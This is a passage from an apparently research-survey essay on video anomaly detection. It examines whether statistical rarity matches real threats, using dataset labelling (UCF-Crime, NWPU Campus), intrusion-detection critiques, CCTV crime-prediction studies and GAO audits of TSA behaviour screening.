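This selection changes what a rarity detector learns. Let $p(x)$ be the density of ordinary behaviour on the street, let $B$ be the set of behaviours that someone removes from the training footage, and let $P(B)$ be their share of the total. A model trained on what remains estimates

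$$p_{\text{train}}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in B \\[4pt] \dfrac{p(x)}{1 - P(B)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Even if one pedestrian in ten jaywalks, the probability of jaywalking in the selected footage is zero, because a person has already removed the behaviour they disapprove of. A detector that fits this footage well still measures rarity, but only relative to the selected footage, so it will flag jaywalkers at any threshold, however common they are in reality.

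Ramachandra and colleagues consider normal-only footage relatively easy to obtain, and for most scenes it probably is. Selecting footage can also be useful, because an engineer can get a common offence flagged by removing it from the training footage, without collecting examples of it. But people can remove only what they notice, so a pickpocket who looks like everyone else stays in the training footage and is treated as normal. Removing footage also cannot make a rare harmless act common, so to stop a detector from flagging wheelchair users, someone would have to add footage of them.

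### UCF-Crime and its thirteen categories

Sultani and colleagues published UCF-Crime in 2018. They chose its anomaly categories for their "significant impact on public safety": abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accidents, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. They considered the cyclists and wheelchair users in the UCSD dataset unrealistic as surveillance anomalies.

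Ten trained annotators searched the video-sharing sites YouTube and LiveLeak for videos of each category. They varied the search terms ("car crash", "road accident") and translated them into languages such as French, Russian and Chinese. They discarded pranks, news footage, compilations, edited videos, anything not filmed by a surveillance camera, and videos in which the anomaly was not clear. They kept 950 anomalous videos and added 950 normal ones, for a total of 128 hours.

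This rule does not depend on how often an event happens. There are 150 videos each of robberies and road accidents, 100 each of burglary and stealing, and 50 of each other type of anomaly, so explosions appear as often as shoplifting. Half of all the videos are anomalous. The collection also favours harm that is easy to see, since the selection would have excluded a video of an unclear theft.

The threat definition is not applied consistently either. On the dataset's page, Sultani and colleagues describe normal videos as ones "where no crime occurred". Yet their anomalous categories include road accidents, which need not be crimes, and their explosion category leaves out explosions that someone sets off on purpose. The "Arrest" category shows police arresting people, which is normally lawful. An arrest may turn violent, and a guard would want to know about one, but it is more often a response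 to harm than a cause of it. Including arrests probably has little effect on published scores, because they make up only five of the 140 anomalous test videos.

Detectors built for the rarity definition did badly on the new labels. Sultani and colleagues trained an existing network to compress and rebuild their normal videos. Its AUROC was 50.6%, about the same as guessing, and its false alarm rate on normal test videos was 27.2%. Another method that learned only from normal footage reached 65.5%. Their own network, which learned from both normal and anomalous videos, reached 75.4%, with a false alarm rate of 1.9%.

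This comparison does not isolate the effect of how an anomaly is defined, because the normal videos come from many different cameras, and a new street or shop could look unfamiliar even when nothing unusual was happening there. Even after training on crimes, the new network could still mistake an unusual event for a harmful one. It raised a false alarm when people suddenly gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

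### Should cycling count?

Zhu and colleagues give the fullest argument for the change. They grant that flagging everything new is "theoretically pleasing", but object that a campus cyclist may be new to the model without being a general security concern. Some events that do matter, such as crimes, have fairly clear definitions and recognisable patterns, so engineers can collect examples and train models on them. This raised performance on UCF-Crime, where the best AUROC Zhu and colleagues list had reached 82.1% by 2020.

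The argument is generally convincing about cycling, although a bicycle may matter in some places, and Cao, Lu and colleagues' *NWPU Campus dataset* includes anomalies that depend on the scene. It is less convincing about crime. Zhu and colleagues themselves name arson, burglary and shoplifting as events that a system may recognise only by following a long sequence and reasoning about causes, so a crime with a clear legal definition may not have a clear visual pattern.

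Ramachandra and Jones object that UCF-Crime poses a different problem, "more akin to activity detection", because its makers fixed the list of anomalous activities in advance. Mantini and colleagues argue more generally that if the events of interest are known, the task reduces to detecting them. Such a system may detect robberies well but miss a kind of harm that isn't on the list. Ramachandra and Jones add that footage from many cameras cannot show which areas of a particular scene are off limits.

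Sultani and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection. They criticise detectors built for a single event, such as violence, because these can't be extended to other events, and they say a detector should ideally need no prior information about the events it is meant to detect. They could reply that their network is trained only with the labels "anomalous" and "normal", not the thirteen category names, so it might learn something that harmful events have in common. But all thirteen categories appear in both the training and the test videos, so a good score can't show whether it has.

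Both sides were defending their own datasets. Two of the three researchers who argued against labelling cycling as anomalous had helped make UCF-Crime, and the other side had made Street Scene and A Day on Campus. They disagree partly about what to call the task. A guard may well prefer a reliable detector of known crimes to a detector of everything new, whatever researchers call it. The substantive problem with a list of known crimes is that it leaves out harms nobody thought to include.

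### Annotators disagree about the same footage

A threat label is useful only if people can agree on when it applies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, had annotators mark the anomalous frames again in the test videos of three datasets: UCF-Crime, XD-Violence (which draws on films as well as web videos) and the newer MSAD. With the original labels, this gave four independent sets of marks for each. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

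$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of judgements on which annotators agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The result was 0.51 for UCF-Crime, 0.68 for XD-Violence and 0.64 for MSAD. On UCF-Crime, then, the annotators achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Some of the disagreement was about whether the videos showed anything anomalous. Liu and colleagues also had the UCF-Crime videos sorted into categories again, and at least 30% of those originally labelled as stealing, shoplifting or burglary were relabelled as normal. They give the example of a person taking a T-shirt in a shop, who could be a thief or a member of staff. The footage alone often doesn't show which.

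The way Sultani and colleagues collected the videos may explain those labels. Their annotators found each clip by searching for a crime, so the uploader had probably already labelled it as a crime. A person or detector given only the footage would not have that information.

Liu and colleagues therefore left these three categories out of their revised scores for UCF-Crime. This makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes many of the harms that look most like ordinary behaviour. They then averaged each detector's results over the four sets of marks. A detector called VadCLIP, whose outputs had not changed, rose from eighth place out of ten to third by average precision, a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than AUROC does when anomalies are scarce.

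### When does a harmful event end?

Annotators in Liu and colleagues' study mostly agreed on when an anomaly began, but less on when it ended. For a typical UCF-Crime video, the standard deviation was half a second for start times and nearly six seconds for end times. Some annotators marked only the most striking moment, while others included the aftermath.

Wani, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-VADU*, argue that the original labels in UCF-Crime and XD-Violence too often stop at the cause of an event. An annotator might mark a gunshot but not the victims collapsing afterwards. The team relabelled both datasets to cover each event from cause to effects, which increased the number of anomalous frames by 39.1% in UCF-Crime and 22.5% in XD-Violence.

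The new labels can reverse a comparison between detectors. Wani and colleagues' own detector prompts a vision-language model to reason through a video step by step. On XD-Violence, its average precision with the original labels was 65.2%, compared with 81.7% for UR-DMU, a detector trained on labelled videos. With the new labels, their detector scored 95.2% and UR-DMU scored 84.5%.

Wani and colleagues take this as evidence that their system follows cause and effect and that the old labels lowered its score for doing so. That may be right, since the score of another system that needs no training on labelled videos also rose, from 62.0% to 75.4%. But the team designed both the detector and the labelling policy, and their detector gained by far the most. A test with labels from an independent group would be more persuasive.

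Whether the aftermath of an incident should count as anomalous depends on what the alert is for. Someone sending an ambulance needs to know about a person lying on the ground even if the attacker has gone, whereas preventing an attack requires spotting the moments before it. UCF-Crime already includes one kind of aftermath in its category for arrests, which usually come after the offence.

*OV-CAVED_UCF-Crime_dataset* relabels UCF-Crime by adding to each video a description of the monitored scene and written queries that specify which events to look for.

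### Labels that attach to places

Collecting crimes from the web also means that a robbery video in UCF-Crime has no matching video of the same shop on a quiet day. A network can then lower its training error by learning to label cramped shops as anomalous.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ShanghaiTech, whose campus footage shows both normal and anomalous events in the same places. They trained a detector on normal videos from some scenes and anomalous videos from others. On three new scenes, its AUROC was 94.6%. They then tested it on anomalous videos from the scenes that had been normal in training, and normal videos from the scenes that had been anomalous. Because the detector had learned where anomalies happened rather than how to recognise them, its AUROC fell to 16.4%, which means that it scored the normal example as more anomalous in about five out of six pairs of normal and anomalous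 examples.

That result came from one detector in a deliberately extreme setup. To check whether the problem persists with more varied training footage, Liu and colleagues used video generators to make harmless clips set in the scenes of UCF-Crime and MSAD anomalies. Across the detectors they tested, the false alarm rate was on average 42 percentage points higher on these clips than on the original normal videos. Oddities in the generated footage may themselves set off a detector, but the result agrees with the one from real footage on ShanghaiTech. A shopkeeper who installs such a system after a robbery could get alerts about ordinary customers.

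## Are harmful acts unusual, and are unusual acts harmful?

Dataset makers can decide which events to label as anomalous, but whether harm and rarity go together outside the dataset is a question of fact. People who argue for a link often conflate the claims that harmful acts look different from ordinary ones, that harmful acts are rare, and that unusual acts are harmful. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

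### Three claims that do not imply one another

In this invented example, three cameras each record 1,000 people, and a behaviour counts as unusual if fewer than 1% of those people do it.

| Camera | Harmful people | Unusual people | The only true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightclub door | 100 people fighting | 5 skateboarders | Harmful acts look different |
| Walkway | 1 pickpocket walking with the crowd | 5 skateboarders | Harmful acts are rare |
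| Shop | 100 shoplifters who seem to be browsing, 5 people smashing display cases | The 5 people smashing display cases | Unusual acts are harmful |

At the nightclub, fighting is easy to distinguish from queueing, but one person in ten is fighting, so it isn't unusual. The only unusual people there are harmless. On the walkway, theft is rare but looks like walking. In the shop, every unusual act is a crime, but theft is common and nearly all of it looks like shopping.

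A detector that flagged unusual behaviour would miss every harmful person at the nightclub and on the walkway, and 100 of the 105 in the shop. It can catch harm reliably only if harmful acts both look different and are rare. It would flag a lone attacker on the walkway, who meets both conditions, but it would also flag the five skateboarders, so five of its six alerts would be false. Whether an alert is worth answering depends on the separate claim that unusual acts are harmful.

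### Denning's premise

Researchers in computer security argued about these claims first. In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed detecting computer intruders by building statistical profiles of normal use. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, quote her premise that exploiting a system's vulnerabilities "involves abnormal use" of the system, so abnormal patterns of use could reveal a security violation.

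Denning listed two open questions, called completeness and soundness, that correspond to the two halves of this section's title. Completeness concerns whether the approach detects most intrusions or misses a significant share of them. Soundness concerns whether it is possible to distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes.

Gates and Taylor complain that 19 years later, researchers had still not tried to answer either question. They had also carried the premise over from single computers to whole networks, where it is less plausible. Gates and Taylor list nine assumptions behind this work and question all of them:

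| Assumption | Gates and Taylor's objection |
|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous | Attackers can find a detector's blind spots and change an attack to fit them |
| Attacks are rare | Hostile scans of networks are very common |
| Anomalous activity is malicious | Faults, new software and sudden surges of interest in a website also cause anomalies |
| Attack-free training data is available | Live traffic contains many scans and worms |
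| Simulated data is representative | The most popular simulated dataset was years old and less varied than real traffic |
| Network traffic is static | Traffic keeps changing, so detectors need retraining |
| False alarm rates above 1% are acceptable | Even 1% can mean thousands of alerts a day |
| "Malicious" means the same everywhere | Organisations have different policies and priorities |
| Administrators can interpret anomalies | Most are too busy to investigate unexplained alerts |

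They also distinguish anomalous events, which depart from what the model predicts, from rare ones, which don't happen often. A familiar kind of message can therefore become anomalous if it suddenly arrives far more often than usual.

Gates and Taylor's best evidence that attacks are not rare comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's network addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. Scans also look different from ordinary traffic. When other researchers grouped internet traffic by its patterns, scanning formed one of the three main groups. As in the nightclub case, the hostile activity is both distinctive and common. Gates and Taylor suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, that detectors should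 now look for legitimate traffic and leave the rest for analysis.

Gates and Taylor acknowledge that the argument depends on counting a scan as an attack. A scan only looks for weaknesses, and they note that some organisations consider it at most a nuisance. For those organisations, attacks may still be rare.

The evidence that anomalies are often harmless is stronger. In 1990, researchers traced the anomalies on a computer science department's network to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new communication protocol and a graduate student's project, none of which was malicious. A 2005 study found eight classes of anomaly in network traffic, and Gates and Taylor count only four of them as potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages and "flash crowds" (surges of legitimate visitors to a site).

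Sites can define "malicious" differently, which limits what any test of a detector can show. A military site that bans peer-to-peer file sharing might treat it as malicious, while a university might consider it normal. The same alerts from the same detector would then give a low false alarm rate at the military site and a high one at the university. Gates and Taylor therefore leave the definition of "malicious" to each site's security policy.

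### From a deviation to something an operator can use

Gates and Taylor recommend that engineers first decide which malicious activities they want to detect, then work out which features of those activities might look anomalous, and build a detector for those features.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave similar advice in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why working networks rarely used anomaly detectors despite the research on them. They describe a "semantic gap" between reporting a deviation and reporting something an operator can act on. If an alert says that a computer's web traffic no longer matches its profile, the operator still has to find out whether someone has broken in or the computer's owner has changed jobs. A more accurate profile of normal use would not answer that, because it would still contain no information about why the traffic changed.

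Sommer and Paxson also argue that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to past examples than at finding activity unlike any of them. They advise engineers to choose a particular kind of attack and explain why the chosen features should reveal it. For a camera, this would mean replacing "find anything unusual on the platform" with something like "find people who climb down onto the track".

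The usual defence of anomaly detection is that a system built to recognise known attacks will miss a new one. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, call detection without complete knowledge of malicious patterns "indispensable" because attackers keep changing their methods. Their example is a tool that learns what requests to a web application normally contain. It can flag a request that hides malicious code, even code it has no record of, because the code contains unusual characters.

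Rimmer and colleagues also have a partial answer to the objection that careful attackers blend in. In an advanced persistent threat, intruders spend a long time inside one organisation's network to steal valuable data. They infect only a few machines and seldom contact the outside, so their entry is hard to spot. But they eventually have to send the stolen data out, and this may be clearly visible in outgoing traffic. An attack can therefore look ordinary most of the time and still deviate at one point. In video, however, a pickpocket may never deviate visibly if the camera can't see their hands.

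The defence still justifies running a deviation detector alongside other tools. But it shows only that the detector can find some new attacks, and Denning's premise requires more than that. Most new attacks might look ordinary, and most deviations might still be harmless. Rimmer and colleagues acknowledge that after 40 years of effort, intrusion detection systems of all kinds regularly raise false alarms and sometimes miss intrusions.

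### Can viewers tell that an incident is coming?

If people can tell from footage that a crime is about to happen, then harmful behaviour must look different in some way, at least shortly before the crime. If they can't, there may be no difference, or it may just be hard for people to see.

In *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues showed 100 scenes from security cameras in British towns and cities to 50 professional observers and 50 people with no experience. Eighteen scenes led up to fights or vandalism. Another 18 matched those as closely as possible but led to no crime, and the remaining 64 were varied neutral scenes. Viewers gave their predictions on a six-point scale.

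Both groups could tell the crime scenes from the neutral ones and even from the matched ones. Viewers who only associated certain streets or crowds with trouble would have struggled with the matched scenes. Gestures and body position were particularly helpful. The professionals did no better than the novices, but Troscianko and colleagues warn that most of the professionals were men and that women may be better at the task, which could have hidden a benefit of experience.

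Later results were less encouraging. *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* (Grant and Williams, 2011) tested 12 camera operators and 12 inexperienced viewers on 24 short scenes, half of which led to an antisocial act. *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that the clips lasted 15 seconds and that the operators were right 55.5% of the time, no better than the novices. That is about 13 of the 24 clips, while guessing would get 12. With so few viewers, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to predict the acts.

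Experience may affect how readily people raise an alarm more than how accurately they predict crime. In *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, 30 police officers and 30 members of the public watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted what would happen next. There was only marginal evidence that the police were more accurate, and only for clips that cut to a black screen. But the police were much more likely to predict a crime, whether or not there was one. This would be like lowering a detector's alarm threshold without much improving how it ranks clips.

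Fights and vandalism are fairly conspicuous, so they are an easy test of whether harm looks different. Theft is a harder test, because thieves try not to attract attention. *Trained police can spot bag thieves before they commit a crime* (Fradera, 2016) describes an experiment in which Corinne Koller and colleagues showed 315 people 12 clips of the build-up to baggage thefts. Each clip contained one to three thieves among 20 to 100 bystanders and was split into three parts of about one to two and a half minutes each. After each part, viewers could name up to three suspects.

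Police officers and detectives did better than psychology students and new police recruits in every part. In the first part, they were the only ones to beat chance. The students named too few people, and the recruits accused too many innocent people. Koller and colleagues suggest that thieves are tense and trying to look normal, while bystanders make no such effort.

This is the best evidence here that harm can leave visible signs even when the offender is trying to hide it. But every clip contained a thief, whereas most real camera footage contains none, so an officer who always looked for up to three suspects would accuse many innocent people. Viewers also had minutes to watch each clip, while Grant and Williams's viewers had seconds, which may partly explain why the police did better than the camera operators.

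Marchment and Gill (2023) screened 7,033 studies for *How robust is the evidence base* and found only 11 that tested whether people can recognise suspicious behaviour. They conclude that accuracy appears to be around chance and that experts do no better than novices. Familiarity with an area and training in what behaviour to look for may improve accuracy. Viewers were also better at telling hostile people from innocent ones when the people on camera had encountered signs of security, which suggests that how much offenders stand out depends partly on whether they feel watched.

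Marchment and Gill add that observers need to know what is normal at each location, since few signs of hostile intent apply everywhere. This supports the rarity definition, because a model of normality supplies that knowledge. The model would still need to measure the gestures, glances and distances between people that viewers rely on.

### Unusual behaviour at airports

The United States tried to identify threats from unusual behaviour on a large scale. By 2012, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

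The officers worked rather like a detector with a threshold, giving points for signs of stress, fear or deception that departed from the local baseline. TSA estimated that they needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. They searched and questioned any passenger whose points reached a set total. They called the police if the total rose further or if they found something such as a forged document.

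In *Aviation Security* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence. At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and called the police for about 8,700 of them. The police arrested 365, or 0.6% of the passengers referred. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA officials said they were rarely if ever told whether a referral involved terrorism.

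Threats are so rare that even useful indicators could have a low yield. A fairer test is whether officers find more when they choose passengers by behaviour than when they choose at random.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, published such a comparison in 2011. At 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers chosen by behaviour and 71,589 chosen at random. Choosing by behaviour was 4 to 52 times more likely to identify a "high-risk" passenger, such as one with a forged document, depending on the outcome measured.

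GAO found several flaws that could have exaggerated this advantage:

- Officers knew which passengers were in the random group and may have searched them less carefully.
- Passengers chosen by behaviour started the screening with enough points for a referral, while those in the random group started at or near zero. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so passengers chosen by behaviour were more likely to meet a police officer and be arrested.
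- Some officers did not follow the random procedure. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger in that position.

The difference in starting points undermines the arrest figures in particular. It would less obviously explain a difference in forged documents, though less careful searching might explain one.

GAO also describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the officers' choices with passengers who had similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the original result more to profiling than to observing behaviour. If they were right, the officers were partly responding to unusual appearance, which is a poor proxy for unusual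 behaviour.

Individual indicators did not hold up well either. The 2011 study reported that 14 of 41 were more common among passengers with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO reanalysed the full records and found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers *without* at least one of those outcomes. (An indicator can be in both groups, since there were several outcomes.)

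These 20 results are weaker evidence against the indicators than they seem. Every passenger in the records had already collected enough points for a referral, so a passenger who showed a weak sign needed fewer strong ones to be referred. This selection can make a weak sign of danger look like a sign of innocence. GAO also considered the records too unreliable to support conclusions either way.

GAO also cites reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people who judged by behaviour identified deception correctly about 54% of the time. Homeland Security objected that this research did not reflect conditions at an airport, and that its officers look for fear and stress rather than lies. The first point has some force, because a passenger with a bomb has more at stake than a typical volunteer in an experiment. GAO replied that some of the studies did involve high stakes, including a police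 interview with an accused murderer. Even an officer who recognised fear perfectly would still stop many people who are only afraid of flying.

TSA later cut its list to 36 indicators, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were news articles, opinion pieces, screenshots of medical websites and the like. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence for the indicators TSA cited them for, and they covered eight of the 36. HSToday reports that TSA nevertheless began training its screeners on the new indicators in August 2017. In a separate review, GAO found that TSA still had no data on whether the programme was effective.

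The remaining 28 indicators may still work, but TSA had run the programme nationally for ten years on the assumption that unusual behaviour points to a threat, and could not show that it did.

### How harm passes as normal

A rarity detector can miss harm for two different reasons. The harmful act may look ordinary, as the pickpocket's does, or it may look distinctive but recur in the training footage often enough for the software to learn it as normal. A formula that Ruff and colleagues use for training data with anomalies mixed in shows the difference:

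$$P = (1 - \eta)P^+ + \eta P^-$$

Here $P^+$ is the distribution of ordinary behaviour, $P^-$ is the threat distribution, and $\eta$ (the Greek letter eta) is the share of harmful behaviour in the footage. The detector learns $P$, the mixture of the two. For any particular behaviour $x$, the density it learns is

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1 - \eta)\,p(x) + \eta\,q(x)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities under ordinary and harmful behaviour. A harmful act passes as normal if either term on the right is large enough to lift the total above the threshold.

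For the pickpocket, the large term is $(1-\eta)\,p(x)$. In the earlier walkway example, 95% of ordinary people and 60% of harmful people walk, and about one track in 10,000 is harmful. The detector learns a probability of 0.94997 for walking. Removing every harmful track from the training footage would raise this only to 0.95, because nearly everyone who walks is ordinary.

At the nightclub door, the large term is $\eta\,q(x)$. Assume that nobody there fights harmlessly, so $p(x) = 0$ for fighting, and that fighting is the only harm, so $q(x) = 1$. With one person in ten fighting, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the detector learns a probability of

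$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

This is ten times the 1% threshold, so the detector doesn't flag fights, even though anyone who fights is certainly harmful. Removing fights from the training footage would solve the problem here, just as leaving jaywalkers out of Street Scene's training footage gets jaywalking flagged.

Whether the detector catches harmful acts depends less on how many there are than on how often they take the same form. If the 100 harmful people at the nightclub committed 20 different kinds of offence in equal numbers, and no ordinary person did anything similar, each kind would have a probability of 0.005 and the detector would flag them all. An act with no harmless counterpart passes as normal only if $\eta\,q(x)$ exceeds the threshold, so the harms most likely to pass are those that recur most often in a given place.

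Cleaning the footage takes work. Gates and Taylor report that the developers of one network detector had to screen a great deal of live traffic to remove scans before training it. They also describe researchers who automated this step by keeping only patterns that appeared on three different days, assuming attacks would not persist that long. At a nightclub with fights every night, this rule would keep the fights in the training footage and might discard a harmless one-off event such as a delivery.

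Clean footage also becomes less representative as people's habits change, so engineers have to update the model. Denning recommended giving recent behaviour more weight, but recent footage also includes any recent harmful acts. Suppose the nightclub's detector starts with perfectly clean footage and its owner keeps adding new footage that nobody has checked. Once the new footage makes up more than a tenth of the total, the learned probability of fighting passes 1% and the detector stops sending alerts for fights.

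## Does context separate harmless deviations from harmful ones?

Marchment and Gill concluded that observers need to know what is normal at each location, and software may need the same knowledge. A runner is ordinary on a running track and alarming on a motorway, so a detector that treats all running alike will misjudge one of them. Researchers call behaviour a contextual anomaly if it is improbable only in its particular place, time or surroundings. If most false alarms come from ignoring context, accounting for it might bring the rarity definition closer to the threat definition.

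### Probability given the circumstances

Ruff and colleagues define a contextual anomaly by replacing the density $p(x)$ with the conditional density $p(x \mid t)$, where $t$ is the context. An average daily temperature below freezing, for example, is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. For a given context, the set of anomalies becomes

$$\mathcal{A}_t = \{x : p(x \mid t) \le \tau\}$$

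Suppose a camera watches a loading door behind a shop. Someone is at the door in 30% of minutes during the eight working hours and in 0.1% of minutes during the other sixteen. A refuse lorry also stops outside for five minutes every day between 6 and 7 a.m. With these invented numbers and a threshold of 0.005, the detector would behave as follows.

| Event | Share of all minutes | Share of minutes at that hour | Alert without the hour | Alert with the hour |
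|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the door at noon | 0.10 | 0.30 | No | No |
| Person at the door at 3 a.m. | 0.10 | 0.001 | No | Yes |
| Refuse lorry at 6 a.m. | 0.0035 | 0.083 | Yes | No |

Adding the hour prevents a false alarm every morning. It also produces an alert for the visitor at 3 a.m., whom the first version does not flag because people stand at that door all day.

Conditioning on location also corrects a problem in the walkway example, where recording which of ten stretches a person stood on cut the probability of long standing from 0.045 to 0.0045. If each stretch has a tenth of all activity, dividing 0.0045 by 0.1 gives 0.045 again.

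### Place, time, company and history

Location within the picture is the easiest context to use, because a fixed camera always shows the same ground at the same pixels. Farhadi Bajestani, Heidari Rahmat Abadi and colleagues (2018), in *AAD*, built a simple system that uses location for traffic cameras. For every pixel, their software counts how often each type of object has appeared there, so a person can be likely on the pavement and unlikely in the road. It also keeps a running average of movement at each spot. After an alert, it halves the weight of everything recorded before, so that it adapts quickly and stops repeating a false alarm, but this would also soon stop a correct alarm about something that was still happening.

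Ramachandra and colleagues suggest using a separate model of normality for each period of the day, giving the example of people entering a cinema at dawn. But the relevant context can change every minute, so time of day is not always enough. Mu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Abnormal Human Behavior Detection in Videos*, point out that walking over a crossing is normal when the light is green and abnormal when it is red.

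Other people and objects can matter too. Pan, Cheng and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Entities*, describe a traveller who walks with a suitcase, stops beside it and leaves without it. The traveller and the suitcase both look ordinary, and only the relation between them changes. Their software detects the people and objects in each frame and predicts the features of each one from earlier frames, using information about all the others. On ShanghaiTech, the full system had an AUROC of 84.5%. When Pan and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between people and objects, the AUROC fell to 79.2%, the largest drop from removing any single part.

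The suitcase example also requires a long history, because a bag is only abandoned once its owner has been gone for a while. The software works with clips of 16 frames, about two-thirds of a second at 25 frames per second. It might detect the owner leaving the bag, but it could not distinguish a traveller who steps away to read a timetable from one who never returns.

Vision-language models can use several kinds of context at once. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) analyses the environment, the objects and the sequence of events in separate branches. In one UCF-Crime video, a sudden increase in brightness at a car park set off a false alarm in the ordinary version of the system. The environment branch, which accounted for cars coming and going there at night, correctly classified the video as normal. In another example, all three branches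 classified a real anomaly as normal.

### One camera or many?

A detector's training determines whether it can use location. Ramachandra and colleagues distinguish single-scene models, which learn from one camera's view and work only for that view, from multi-scene models, which learn a single standard of normality from many unrelated cameras.

A single-scene model can learn that people walk on the grass on the left of the picture but never on the right. A pooled model can't learn this from position, because the same position shows grass on one camera and a road on another. It can't learn it by recognising grass either, because both patches are grass. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats dependence on location and dependence on context as separate requirements.

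Pooling also forces every scene to share one standard. If camera $s$ supplies a share $w_s$ of the training footage, the pooled model learns

$$p_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_s w_s\, p(x \mid s)$$

Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of a lorry reversing up to a building, which is normal at a loading dock and may be anomalous elsewhere. Suppose this happens in 4% of clips from a dock and never outside a school. A model trained on equal numbers of clips from both cameras learns a probability of 2% and, with a threshold of 0.5%, does not flag the lorry at either place. Adding the same number of clips from each of 41 more cameras without docks lowers the probability to 0.09%, so the model flags the lorry at both. Because the model uses one probability for both places, no threshold makes it flag the lorry at the school but not at the dock.

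*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) proves a general version of this for still images. If a system computes the same features for a subject in two different settings, any rule based on those features gives the same answer for both, so the rule must be wrong in at least one setting when the correct answers differ. The proof does not rule out pooled training, because a network that receives enough of the background can infer the setting. But many video detectors crop the picture closely around each person or vehicle, which discards most of that information.

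Recent research has largely neglected location. Mumcu and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on video anomaly detection from five major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and none built a model of what is normal at each location. They then used Street Scene to test three detectors that rely on pretrained models, without training them on the scene. The detectors had scored between 80% and 85% on UCF-Crime, but their AUROC on Street Scene was 49%, 53% and 56%. Two single-scene models had reached 67%.

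Besides being trained on the same street, the single-scene models had the advantage that the dataset's makers had chosen training footage without jaywalkers. One of those makers, Michael Jones, is also an author of the comparison. A fourth detector, trained on labelled videos, classified every frame of Street Scene as normal. Mumcu and colleagues give it an AUROC of 0%, but the usual half credit for ties would make it 50%.

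Mumcu and colleagues accept that a general model is useful for detecting common harms such as burglary and saves retraining for every camera. Their main example against it is a boxing match, where a general detector tends to flag the boxers. A model trained on that hall would learn that fighting is normal inside the ring and anomalous in the audience. This is a good argument for using a single-scene model in the boxing hall, but such a model would also learn to ignore the fights at the nightclub door.

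### NWPU Campus

Until 2023, no dataset tested whether one detector could apply different standards in different scenes. *A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced NWPU Campus to test this. The dataset contains about 16 hours of video recorded at 43 outdoor locations on a university campus. Volunteers acted out most of the anomalies and, where possible, harmless versions of them, such as walking up to a fence and leaving without climbing it. The training videos contain only normal events.

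Cao and colleagues list 28 classes of anomaly and mark four as dependent on the scene: cycling on a footpath, making a wrong turn, driving a truck and taking photographs in a restricted area. A left turn, for instance, is normal on most roads but anomalous where a rule forbids it.

Their detector predicts what each person or vehicle will look like next, and it takes the scene into account in four steps:

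1. The software finds each person or vehicle and crops the video around it.
2. A second network summarises a picture of the background, with people and vehicles masked out. Cao and colleagues first train this network to tell the scenes apart.
3. A conditional variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds data with some extra information to hand, rebuilds the features of the crop with the help of the background summary.
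4. The system predicts the next frame from the rebuilt features and uses the prediction error as the anomaly score.

A bicycle should produce a small reconstruction error on a road where the training footage contains bicycles, and a larger one on a footpath, because the network has not learned to reconstruct bicycles against that background.

Adding scene information raised the AUROC on NWPU Campus from 65.8% to 68.2%. The gain was much larger, from 70.4% to 82.7%, on ShanghaiTech-sd, a small dataset that Cao and colleagues made from ShanghaiTech videos of four scenes. This is probably because more of the anomalies in ShanghaiTech-sd depend on the scene. Only four of the 28 anomaly classes in NWPU Campus do, while every test video in ShanghaiTech-sd contains cycling, which counts as normal in one scene and anomalous in the other three.

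How Cao and colleagues built ShanghaiTech-sd limits what the larger gain can show about harm. Cycling was an anomaly throughout the original dataset, and they made it normal in one scene by moving clips of cyclists into that scene's training footage. The detector's output matched the new definition well, but the change did not make cycling there any safer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores on NWPU Campus have risen since then. *Scene-Dependent Prediction in Latent Space for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 75.6% with a generative model that learns how events and scenes go together. *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reached 76.9% with a network that takes the camera's number as an input.

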